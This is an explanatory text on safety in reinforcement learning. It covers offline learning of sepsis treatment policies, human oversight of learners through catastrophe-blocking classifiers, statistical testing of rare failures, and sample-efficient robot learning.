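*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed set of past records, with no new interaction. It needs no simulator, but people must already have recorded enough of their own interactions. This sets $n$, the number of training interactions in the sum of harm from training and use, to zero. By that count no learner can be more sample-efficient, and any harm comes only from using the policy, as with training purely in simulation.

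Researchers have studied this approach closely in the treatment of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report that sepsis kills more than 270,000 people a year in the United States. In *septic shock*, blood pressure falls dangerously low. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust the doses over hours or days. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the patient's measurements, the action is a dose, and the reward depends largely on survival. Nobody would test an untrained policy on such patients, but hospitals hold records of many thousands of them.

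### How rare treatments come to look good

Many offline methods estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. A typical method works as follows:

1. For each recorded step, the learner computes a target, which is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

2. To value the next state $s'$, it takes the highest estimate among all the actions possible there, including ones that doctors hardly ever took.
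3. It moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target, and repeats this over all the records many times.
4. The finished policy picks the action with the highest estimate in each state.

An estimate based on few records can easily be much too high or much too low. Choosing the highest estimate favours those that are too high, just as training in a flawed model favours actions whose value the model overestimates. An offline learner can't correct these errors by trying the treatment.

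Suppose doctors gave the usual dose to 1,000 patients, of whom 850 survived, and a high dose to five similar patients. The true survival rates are 85 per cent for the usual dose and 60 per cent for the high one, but the learner has only the records.

The estimated survival rate for the usual dose is 85 per cent, with a standard error of about one percentage point. The estimate for the high dose would be right on average over many sets of records. But the learner picks the high dose only when that estimate is above 85 per cent, which requires all five patients who received it to have survived. The probability of that is $0.6^5$, or about 8 per cent. So whenever the learner picks the high dose, its estimate is 100 per cent, but the true survival rate is 60 per cent, and 25 more patients in every 100 die than with the usual dose.

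More options make such a mistake more likely. If ten rare doses each have a true survival rate of 60 per cent and each is given to five patients, the chance that all five survive on at least one dose is about 55 per cent. Step 2 also spreads the mistake backwards, so any earlier treatment that tends to bring patients into this state gets credit for the false 100 per cent survival rate.

*Extrapolation error* is the error in the estimated value of actions that the records rarely or never contain. A neural network estimates a value even for a dose that no patient received, and nothing in the records can correct that estimate.

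### Coverage

*Coverage* is how well the records represent the states and actions that a policy would produce. A common measure is the largest ratio

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

where $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the share of the policy's steps that it would spend taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of such steps in the records. In the example, a policy that always gives the high dose has a ratio of 1 to 5/1,005, or 201. For a policy that always gives the usual dose, the ratio is 1.005. If a policy takes an action that the records never contain, the ratio is infinite.

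Real patients differ in too many ways for a learner to keep a separate estimate for each combination of measurements, so it has to generalise from a limited set of features. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) studies a simple case in which, under every policy, an action's true value is a weighted sum of the features, and the records cover all the features well. Even then, in the worst case, the number of records needed to estimate the value of a single policy grows exponentially with the number of steps, whatever the method.

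Errors can multiply because the estimate at each step depends on the estimate at the next. If errors doubled at every step, an error of one millionth would exceed 1 after 20 steps. The theorem does not rule out better results when the new policy stays close to what doctors already did, or when the features meet stronger conditions.

### Pessimistic methods

Pessimism, which *ActSafe* and SOOPER apply to costs, can also protect an offline learner. For example, the learner can rank actions by a lower confidence limit instead of the estimate. With five survivors out of five, the one-sided 95 per cent lower limit on the survival rate is 55 per cent. The same limit for the usual dose is 83 per cent, so a pessimistic learner keeps to the usual dose.

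*Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, gets a similar effect without confidence limits. During training, it pushes down the estimates of actions that the policy favours and pushes up the estimates of actions in the records. For a single decision, with a separate estimate for each action, one version of the method gives

$$\hat Q_{\text{cons}}(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

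where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often the new policy takes the action, $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often doctors took it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a policy that always gives the high dose, the fraction is again 201. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the estimate falls by 0.2, from 100 to 80 per cent survival, which puts it below the usual dose. The estimate for the usual dose hardly changes.

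Pessimistic methods reject treatments that are better but rare in the records. Even if the high dose saved 95 per cent of patients, five records couldn't establish it. The dose would need 17 survivors in a row before its lower limit passed that of the usual dose, and an offline learner can't collect them. For this reason, the guarantees for pessimistic methods usually compare the learned policy with the best policy that the records cover, which may be much worse than the best possible one. If nearly all doctors make the same mistake, the learner will probably copy it. The designers also have to choose $\alpha$ without trying the resulting policies on patients. If $\alpha$ is too low, the overestimates return, and if it is too high, the policy does little more than imitate the doctors.

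### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment from records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They trained it on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, and tested it on eRI, a larger database from many American hospitals.

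- States: 750 groups of patients with similar measurements.
- Actions: 25 combinations of a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose, with a new choice every four hours.
- Reward: plus 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and minus 100 if not.

The program counted how often each action led from one state to another and calculated the policy with the highest expected return. Komorowski and colleagues reported that the treatments it selected had a reliably higher value, on average, than the doctors' treatments. In the independent test data, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the program's choices. On average, the program recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors gave.

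Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, explained that they had guarded against extrapolation error by restricting the program to actions that doctors had taken fairly often. This restriction removes the most extreme guesses. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of the recorded patients had received the recommended treatment, but in the other 237, at most 5 per cent had.

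They also used their model to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. It predicted 22.47 per cent mortality, and the actual rate was 22.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the model reproduces ordinary care, but much weaker evidence about the program's policy, because that policy takes other actions.

### Grading a policy that nobody has tried

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how a new policy would perform from data gathered under a different one. The AI Clinician's reported advantage depends on it. The usual technique, *importance sampling*, gives each patient $i$ a weight:

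$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)} \qquad\qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $G_i$ is the patient's total reward, and the weight is large if the new policy would probably have made the same decisions as the doctors. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes this the *weighted* version, whose estimates vary less than those of the plain version but can be biased in small samples.

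Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that importance sampling in effect keeps only the patients whose treatment matched the new policy. If the policy always makes a definite choice, a single dose that differs from it gives the patient zero weight in the estimate. The average patient in the AI Clinician's data had about 14 decisions. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time, independently at each step, one patient in 16,384 would match on all 14. Even with 80 per cent agreement, only 4 per cent of patients would count. Gottesman and colleagues found that every version of importance sampling they considered was unreliable for sepsis.

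Softening the policy so that it sometimes chooses other doses keeps more patients in the calculation, but a few may still dominate it. The *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, is a standard measure of how much they dominate. If one patient has a weight of 100 and 99 others each have a weight of one, the 100 patients provide about as much information as four equally weighted patients.

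Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, showed that ranking policies from past records can go badly wrong. They evaluated a policy that never gives any drug, and in most of their runs it scored better than the doctors. They argued that the same flaw affected the AI Clinician's score.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the zero-drug policy matches only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician can't have benefited in the same way, because it recommends higher vasopressor doses than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had built their own model from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors, so the results couldn't show whether the original work was reproducible.

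The last objection is fair. But the explanation of the zero-drug score also means that the method can favour a policy because of which patients' treatment happens to match it. The AI Clinician's tendency to recommend more vasopressor rules out one form of this bias, but not every form. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult, and said the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

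Another technique, *fitted Q-evaluation*, estimates the new policy's values directly, so it doesn't need whole courses of treatment to match. But it has to estimate values for actions that doctors rarely took, which brings back extrapolation error. It was recently used to evaluate VentPilot, an offline system that recommends ventilator settings. *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes how the evaluation favoured VentPilot over the doctors, though no patient had been assigned to treatment guided by it.

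### Hidden confounding

Doctors choose doses partly based on things they don't record, such as a patient's colour or how quickly the patient is getting worse. If these things also affect survival, estimates of the dose's effect from the records will be biased. This is called *hidden confounding*, and it can mislead a learner even about common treatments.

Suppose that a drug has no effect. Half of the patients look well, and 90 per cent of them survive. The other half look ill, and 50 per cent of them survive. Doctors give the drug to 80 per cent of the patients who look ill and 20 per cent of those who look well. If nobody records how the patients looked, survival appears to be 58 per cent with the drug and 82 per cent without it, and a learner would estimate that the drug causes 24 extra deaths per 100 patients.

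More records only make the wrong estimate more precise. Pessimism doesn't help much either, because the confidence limits narrow around 58 and 82 per cent.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag learned a treatment policy from records generated by a simple sepsis simulator. They estimated the policy's performance using weighted importance sampling and a model fitted to the data. When they ran the policy in the simulator, it did poorly, which showed that both estimates were too high. The equivalent check with real patients is a prospective trial.

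### Vasopressin timing in the records

OVISS, a 2025 study by Kalimouttou and colleagues, covers a narrower decision than the AI Clinician. Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first and may add a second drug, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays low. Kalimouttou and colleagues tried to learn a rule for when to add it. The only choice, made once an hour for up to 120 hours, is whether to start vasopressin. They learned the rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

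The rule would have given vasopressin to 87 per cent of the patients in the external records, whereas doctors gave it to 31 per cent. It would have started vasopressin at a lower median dose of norepinephrine, 0.20 rather than 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when treatment agreed with the rule, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 9 to 27 per cent. Off-policy evaluation also favoured the rule over the doctors in the external data. In the 628 Californian patients held back for testing, the interval was too wide to tell which was better.

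Few of the records cover patients treated exactly when the rule recommended. The rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 patients who received it at some point, but doctors started it in the recommended hour for only 338 of them.

The link with mortality also depended on design choices. It lost statistical significance when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps, lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 or weighted each part of the reward equally. Their reward combined survival with blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. Komorowski and colleagues, defending the AI Clinician, had argued for rewarding survival alone, because treatments that improve short-term measurements can worsen survival.

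Kalimouttou and colleagues checked for confounding in several ways. They tested for an effect on an outcome the rule couldn't plausibly influence, whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour, and found none. They also calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were linked to both survival and agreement with the rule by a risk ratio of 1.46. By the same formula, a risk ratio of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. The care team's attentiveness could plausibly be such a factor, because an attentive team may start vasopressin early and also spot other problems early. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention this possibility.

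Other studies of past records disagree. Sacha and colleagues (2025) used the public databases MIMIC-IV and eICU, which also supplied two of the three external test sets for OVISS. The Society of Critical Care Medicine reports in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* that they found no link between the time to vasopressin and mortality after adjusting for how ill the patients were. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, De Nadal (2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol withholds vasopressin until norepinephrine reaches 0.25 micrograms. Mortality was 31 per cent when doctors followed the protocol and 53 per cent when they didn't. OVISS would often have started the drug below that threshold, so two retrospective studies can link lower mortality to conflicting rules.

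Earlier randomised trials also give reason for caution. *ABC's of AI*, a doctors' guide to reading such studies, cites pooled trials in which drugs of this type reduced the risk of death by about 5 per cent, with an interval that includes no effect. It describes the benefit in OVISS as larger than expected.

### A randomised trial of earlier vasopressin

In autumn 2026, a randomised trial of 3,959 patients at 13 American hospitals tested whether starting vasopressin earlier helps in septic shock (Quotidiano Sanità, *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero*, 2026). Earlier treatment improved neither mortality nor any other outcome (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, *Septischer Schock*, 2026).

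The trial appears to be VASSPR, whose design Peltan and colleagues describe in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*. Hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched between two strategies in random order. Under one, the advice was to add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and under the other, to wait until it reached 0.4. Because the order was random, a doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient couldn't determine the patient's assigned strategy.

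An odds ratio of 0.81, as in OVISS, would lower a death rate of 40 per cent to about 35 per cent. A comparison of 3,959 patients has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, or more after allowing for the grouping by hospital, so the trial had a fair chance of detecting an effect of that size. However, doctors were free to depart from the advice, which would have made the two groups more alike.

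The trial didn't test the OVISS rule, which bases the start of vasopressin on each patient's condition and may start it between those two thresholds or outside them. A personalised rule could help even if earlier treatment doesn't help on average. But the benefit would have to come from choosing the right patients and the right moment, and the rule excludes few patients, giving the drug to nearly nine in ten.

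Kalimouttou and colleagues tested the rule only on past records, and they call for randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the team plans to introduce the rule in clinical settings.

### The first patients

Learning the OVISS rule put no patient at risk, but following it would change the treatment of many patients at once. In a group of 10,000 like those in the external records, about 5,600 more would receive vasopressin. If the drug caused a serious complication in 1 in 100 of them, 56 people would be harmed. The real rate is uncertain. In de Nadal's study, among patients whose treatment broke the protocol, an irregular heart rhythm developed in 9 of the 19 who received vasopressin too early and 5 of the 38 who should have received it but didn't. Those groups are small, and they may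 have differed in other ways.

Zero harm during learning is therefore little evidence of safety at first use, and avoiding exploration can even make a mistake last longer. In the example with two doses, the learner switches to the high dose because all five patients who received it happened to survive. If it kept updating its estimates and three of the next five patients survived, as expected, the high dose's record would be eight survivors out of ten. That is below the usual dose's 85 per cent, so the learner would switch back after about one extra death. A policy learned offline is not corrected in this way unless somebody monitors the results, and until then it causes 25 extra deaths for every 100 patients.

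## Does faster learning help or hinder human oversight?

A person who watches a learner can stop some mistakes before they do harm, and shorter training is easier to watch in full. One engineer could sit through a whole three-hour USB session, which had at most 108,000 actions at ten a second. At that rate, 100 million steps would take 116 days without a break.

Watching a session is easier than judging every action in it. If a person needs 0.8 seconds to decide whether an action is dangerous, judging 108,000 actions takes 24 hours. To keep up, the person must slow the robot down, judge whole movements instead of single actions, or hand part of the job to a program. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned program already decides when to correct the robot, and a person can still take over.

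### Blocking catastrophes in three Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could oversee the start of training and then hand the oversight to a program. During that first stage, the person watched every step, whereas a learner with a mentor chooses when to ask.

1. The learner plays a slowed-down video game and proposes an action at each step.
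2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the learner receives a penalty.
3. After about four hours, the researchers train a classifier, a neural network that imitates the person's decisions. They set it to block too much rather than too little, because a missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm.
4. The classifier takes over at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours of play.

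Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. All three could be avoided at the last moment, so the person didn't have to play well to prevent them.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
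| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 1 per 10,000 frames, down from 1 per 200 |

Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking them didn't noticeably slow its learning. In Road Runner, where the ways to die were more varied, the classifier missed some of them. Deaths fell fiftyfold, to one per 10,000 frames, but that is still about 100 deaths in a million frames.

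### Forgetting

A learner may still need blocking after it has been trained to avoid catastrophic actions. Saunders and colleagues tested a second learner that received the penalties but was free to carry out those actions after the person's shift ended. This learner caused far fewer catastrophes than one with no oversight, but it never stopped causing them, although the penalty in Pong and Road Runner was larger than anything it could gain in an episode.

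In Pong, the cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses an old skill as its weights change to improve a new one. A learner that avoids the bottom of the screen stops collecting examples of what happens there. Later updates can erase the avoidance, and the learner has to repeat the mistake to relearn the avoidance.

To check this explanation, the researchers took a learner that had mastered Pong under the classifier's protection and counted the catastrophes it still attempted. It attempted 12 per 1,000 episodes while its weights kept changing and 3 per 1,000 once they were frozen. The remaining attempts came from randomness in how it picked actions, since it attempted none when that was removed too. Removing the randomness while the weights kept changing raised the rate to 79 per 1,000.

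A policy that quickly reaches a good level of performance still needs watching if it continues to learn. Designers can freeze the policy, keep the classifier running, or keep records of old accidents in the training data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) took the last approach in *Look Before You Leap*, storing safe and unsafe experiences separately in simulated tasks. They found that a learner without separate storage kept having catastrophes after its performance had levelled off.

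### How long a person has to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's working time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes that the classifier needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each such attempt. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the learner attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and 120 examples were enough:

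$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

After about 200,000 frames, the learner had mostly learned to avoid the forbidden area, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the person had started with a learner already this careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching.

A more efficient learner can therefore need longer oversight. Suppose a learner needs only 10,000 frames to learn to avoid the area, and $\rho$ jumps from 166 to 100,000 at that point. By then, the person has about 60 of the 120 examples. The other 60 take another six million observations, or about 56 days. This learner is 20 times as efficient as the original at avoiding the hazard, but the person has to watch it about 300 times as long.

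In other games, slow learning prolongs human oversight. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can die by walking off a ledge, and the learning algorithms of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would need two and a half years to watch them. Saunders and colleagues conclude that efficient learners can shorten this oversight by encountering every kind of hazard early, but can lengthen it by avoiding a known hazard before the classifier has enough examples.

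Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, found a case where sample efficiency helped human oversight. The task was to cross a small grid without stepping into water. A person oversaw two learners, one that planned with a learned model and a less efficient one without a model, and the researchers trained a separate classifier on the person's decisions about each. After 1,000 steps of oversight, the classifier for the learner with a model agreed with the person on 89 per cent of test cases, and the other classifier on 78 per cent. After 2,000 steps, the figures were 100 and 86 per cent. The researchers think the learner with a model visited a more useful mix of situations.

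Missing a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm, so accuracy, which weights the two equally, isn't the most important measure here. After 750 steps, the efficient learner's classifier was 85 per cent accurate, compared with 55 per cent for the other, but it missed 8 per cent of unsafe actions while the other missed none. After 1,000 steps, the efficient learner's classifier missed none and the other missed 4 per cent. The grid also had only one kind of hazard, close to the start, so the efficient learner had little chance to make encounters with it rare.

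Researchers can also keep the learner making mistakes while the person is watching. Xu, Liu and colleagues hid the penalties for catastrophes during this phase, so that the learner wouldn't quickly learn to avoid obstacles, and sometimes started it right beside an obstacle. A person then needed three to five hours to label enough examples. In simulation, the only drawback is the time this takes. On real hardware, it means encouraging dangerous attempts and relying on the person to block every one.

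It may be safer to train the classifier on one learner and use it to protect another. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues' classifier blocked every catastrophe by learners that it hadn't seen in training, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden area. An error-prone learner in a simulator could supply the examples, and an efficient one could then practise on the real machine under the classifier's protection. Transferring the classifier between learners has worked for a simple hazard, but the Road Runner results suggest that varied hazards would be much harder.

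### The rule of three

Overseers also have to decide whether a finished policy is safe enough to use. They need to know how often it fails, but a short training run gives them little evidence about rare failures.

Suppose that a policy completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5 per cent:

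$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in this *rule of three* comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their first series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3 per cent, but not one of 2 per cent.

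To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. This number doesn't depend on how many steps the policy trained for, so a policy that took an hour to learn needs as many trials as one that took a year. If one trial fails, testers need about 47,000 trials in total.

Robot researchers usually run far fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, cites a protocol of 50 hardware trials for each task, policy and condition. Even if all 50 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8 per cent, according to *Physical AI* (2026). That survey also warns that trials on the same set-up or with the same operator may not be independent. If the camera on a test bench is slightly out of place, even 30,000 trials there may be a poor guide to how a robot performs with its camera in the right position.

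*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts a trial as a failure if the policy breaks a safety limit or doesn't complete its task. If only broken safety limits counted, a robot that falls over at once could pass a safety test by never getting near a hazard.

A policy also has to be much safer than required to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it gets through 30,000 trials without a failure only 5 per cent of the time. It passes 37 per cent of the time if the rate is 1 in 30,000, and 74 per cent of the time if the rate is 1 in 100,000.

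### When testing takes longer than training

One attempt at the USB task lasts up to 12 seconds, so a three-hour training session fits 900 full-length attempts. Testing the policy on 30,000 such attempts would take 100 hours, not counting resets. If a better algorithm cut training from three hours to 18 minutes, the total training and testing time on the real arm would fall only from 103 hours to 100.3.

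Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found the same imbalance in simulation. They needed fewer than 300,000 episodes to train a humanoid to stand without falling. The finished policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one fall. They also compared 50 versions of the policy from different stages of training. Random testing found no falls in 36 of them, so it could not distinguish the best of these from the worst.

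More exposure in testing doesn't always cause more harm. If engineers stop at the first failure, each version of a policy causes at most one accident, however unsafe it is. But they then have to fix the policy and test it again, and each new version can cause another accident. Stopping at the first failure also doesn't make testing acceptable if that failure could be fatal.

An alternative is to release the policy gradually and keep collecting evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this approach for self-driving cars, in which a small early release limits the risk and safe driving then justifies a larger one. For example, suppose a robot policy has completed 3,000 trials without a failure and is then deployed on ten robots that each make 100 attempts a day. After 27 days without a failure, the total reaches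 30,000 failure-free attempts.

This works only if the policy stays the same. If the robots learn from each day's work and update every night, each version runs for only 1,000 trials, which can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 334. Efficient learning makes this worse, because the policy can change substantially in a day while evidence about it builds up no faster.

Engineers can reuse some of the safety evidence from before a change if they have good reason to think the change made the system no more dangerous. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) analyses this for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. The weight of the winter record depends on how confident the assessors are that summer driving is at least as safe. A policy that has just relearned part of its behaviour may have forgotten some of what it learned earlier, which is a reason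 to doubt that it is at least as safe as before.

### Choosing where to test

Testers can learn more from each trial by concentrating on situations where failure is likely. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict which starting positions would make the humanoid fall. The finished policy fell too rarely to provide examples, so they used falls by earlier, weaker versions. With this predictor, they typically found a fall within 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing.

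Testing from difficult starting positions exaggerates the failure rate, so the researchers corrected their estimate with importance sampling, the same kind of weighting used in the sepsis research. This method needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 per cent reliability, while random testing needed 510,000.

The predictor needs past failures to learn from, just as the Atari classifier needed attempted catastrophes. A learner that makes few mistakes in training gives the predictor fewer examples. The predictor can also miss failures that look nothing like those of the learner's earlier versions.

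Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, look for the boundary between conditions that a policy can handle and conditions that it can't. Their method decides whether a trained policy may run an industrial plant, and they tested it on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical process. It gives each simulated run a score for safety and recovery, with 0.8 as the pass mark. After some initial runs, it picks the next test conditions $x$, such as a level of sensor noise and a control delay, by maximising

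$$a(x) = -|\mu(x) - h| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\,w(x)$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the predicted score, $h$ the pass mark and $\sigma(x)$ the uncertainty of the prediction. The weight $w(x)$ is high for conditions the plant is likely to operate under, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms. Testers learn little from a run that will almost certainly pass or fail, so the formula favours predicted scores near the pass mark, uncertain predictions and realistic conditions.

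A neural network then estimates the policy's failure rate from these runs. The method adds a safety margin, based on how far the network underestimated the risk of 500 other policies, and compares the total with a limit of 5 per cent. With a margin of two percentage points, the method would approve a policy with an estimated rate of 2 per cent and reject one with 7 per cent. If the estimate is 4 per cent, it is below the limit but the total is above it, so the method abstains and a conventional controller runs the plant.

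Across the two simulations, 4.4 per cent of the policies that DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best competing method. DEPLOY-RL reached a definite decision on 88.6 per cent of policies. The share of unsafe approvals rose to 16.4 per cent when it did not have the option to abstain. The boundary search took 152 simulated runs per policy on average, while the competing methods took between 185 and 320.

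These results don't solve the problem of rare accidents. A limit of 5 per cent permits 1,500 failures in 30,000 runs, and 59 random trials without a failure are enough to show that a policy meets it. DEPLOY-RL is more useful for policies that sometimes fail but still meet the limit. A policy that fails 3 per cent of the time would complete 59 trials without a failure only about one time in six. The count of 152 also excludes the runs needed to calibrate the safety margin, which would add another 250,000 at 500 runs for each of the 500 policies, all in simulation.

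The method's guarantee allows up to a 10 per cent chance of approving an unsafe policy, averaged over policies like those used for calibration. It also depends on the simulator and the operating conditions engineers specify. When real conditions differed from the specified ones by 30 per cent, unsafe approvals rose to 19.4 per cent, or 9.2 per cent if the method kept recalibrating. Jang and colleagues therefore recommend also running the policy in shadow mode, where it proposes actions while the existing controller keeps running the plant. Shadow mode adds no risk, but it can't show how the plant would respond to the policy's actions.

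## What do robots that learn on real hardware show?

Robots that learn on real hardware now need far less data than they once did. If sample efficiency makes learning safer, these robots should also fall, break things and need rescuing less often.

Early systems relied on large amounts of pooled data. QT-Opt, for example, learned grasping from attempts by several robots working in parallel. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that such systems learned largely from scratch and focused on short tasks.

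In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a four-legged robot learned to walk on each of several surfaces in 20 minutes. It used fewer than 20,000 actions, or about 17 minutes of data, and the remaining time was spent starting the software and resetting and turning the robot. After five minutes, the robot could inch forward but was unstable. After ten, it took large steps but couldn't keep its balance. It didn't move more cautiously and stay upright until after 15 minutes, so it spent much of its training moving in ways that made a fall likely. It fell much less often on memory foam than on hard ground, although its feet often caught on the foam's fabric cover.

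*DayDreamer* (2022) used a learned model of the environment. In one hour, a four-legged robot learned from scratch to roll off its back, stand up and walk. A robot that can get up by itself doesn't need a person to right it after every fall. Two robot arms took eight to ten hours to learn to pick up and place objects. According to *DayDreamer*, many hours of practice cause wear that may require repair, and the team printed a protective shell for the walking robot. Efficient learners therefore still fall and wear out, but these remarks include no rates, so they don't show whether faster learners do so less often.

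### How RL Token learns

More recent systems start with a robot that can already do most of the task. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced in March 2026. The method combines a large vision-language-action model with a small network that learns to edit the movements the model outputs.

1. Operators control the robot remotely to record between one and ten hours of demonstrations, and the researchers train the large model further on these recordings. They also train an extra network to compress the model's internal description of the scene into a short list of numbers, the *RL token*. They then freeze both.
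2. The frozen model attempts the task for a while, so the learner begins with examples of competent behaviour.
3. During practice, the frozen model proposes the next second of movement, which is 50 actions. A small network called the *actor* receives this proposal, the RL token and readings such as the robot's joint positions. It outputs its own version of the first ten actions.
4. An operator decides when the actor takes over, usually just before the hardest part of the task. The operator can also correct the robot by remote control, and marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
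5. Another small network, the *critic*, learns from these labels to estimate the future reward of a set of actions. The actor learns to raise this estimate without straying too far from the proposal.

The actor's training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-Q(x,a) + \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a\rVert^2\right]$$

where $Q(x,a)$ is the critic's estimate for actions $a$ in situation $x$, $\tilde a$ is the frozen model's proposal, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for straying. Suppose an edit raises the estimate by 0.1 and lies at a squared distance of 0.05 from the proposal. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 0.05 and the edit is worthwhile. With $\beta = 4$, the penalty is 0.2, so the actor stays closer to the proposal. To stop the actor from simply copying, training hides the proposal from it half the time.

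The robot learned to drive a small screw with an electric screwdriver, fasten a zip tie, plug in an Ethernet cable and plug in a charger. Each task took 400 to 1,000 attempts and produced 15 minutes to five hours of robot data. Success at the screw insertion alone rose from 20 to 65 per cent. When the robot also had to do the earlier stages of the task, the reported improvement was 40 per cent for the screw and 60 per cent for the zip tie. The frozen model was already reliable at the Ethernet and charger tasks, where the main gain was a threefold increase in speed.

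The quoted training times leave out much of the work. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) explains that the 15 minutes of Ethernet data took two hours to collect, because of resets and other delays. The times also exclude the demonstrations and all the data used to train the large model. At 50 actions a second, 15 minutes is 45,000 real interactions, more than twice as many as the walking robot needed, and five hours is 900,000.

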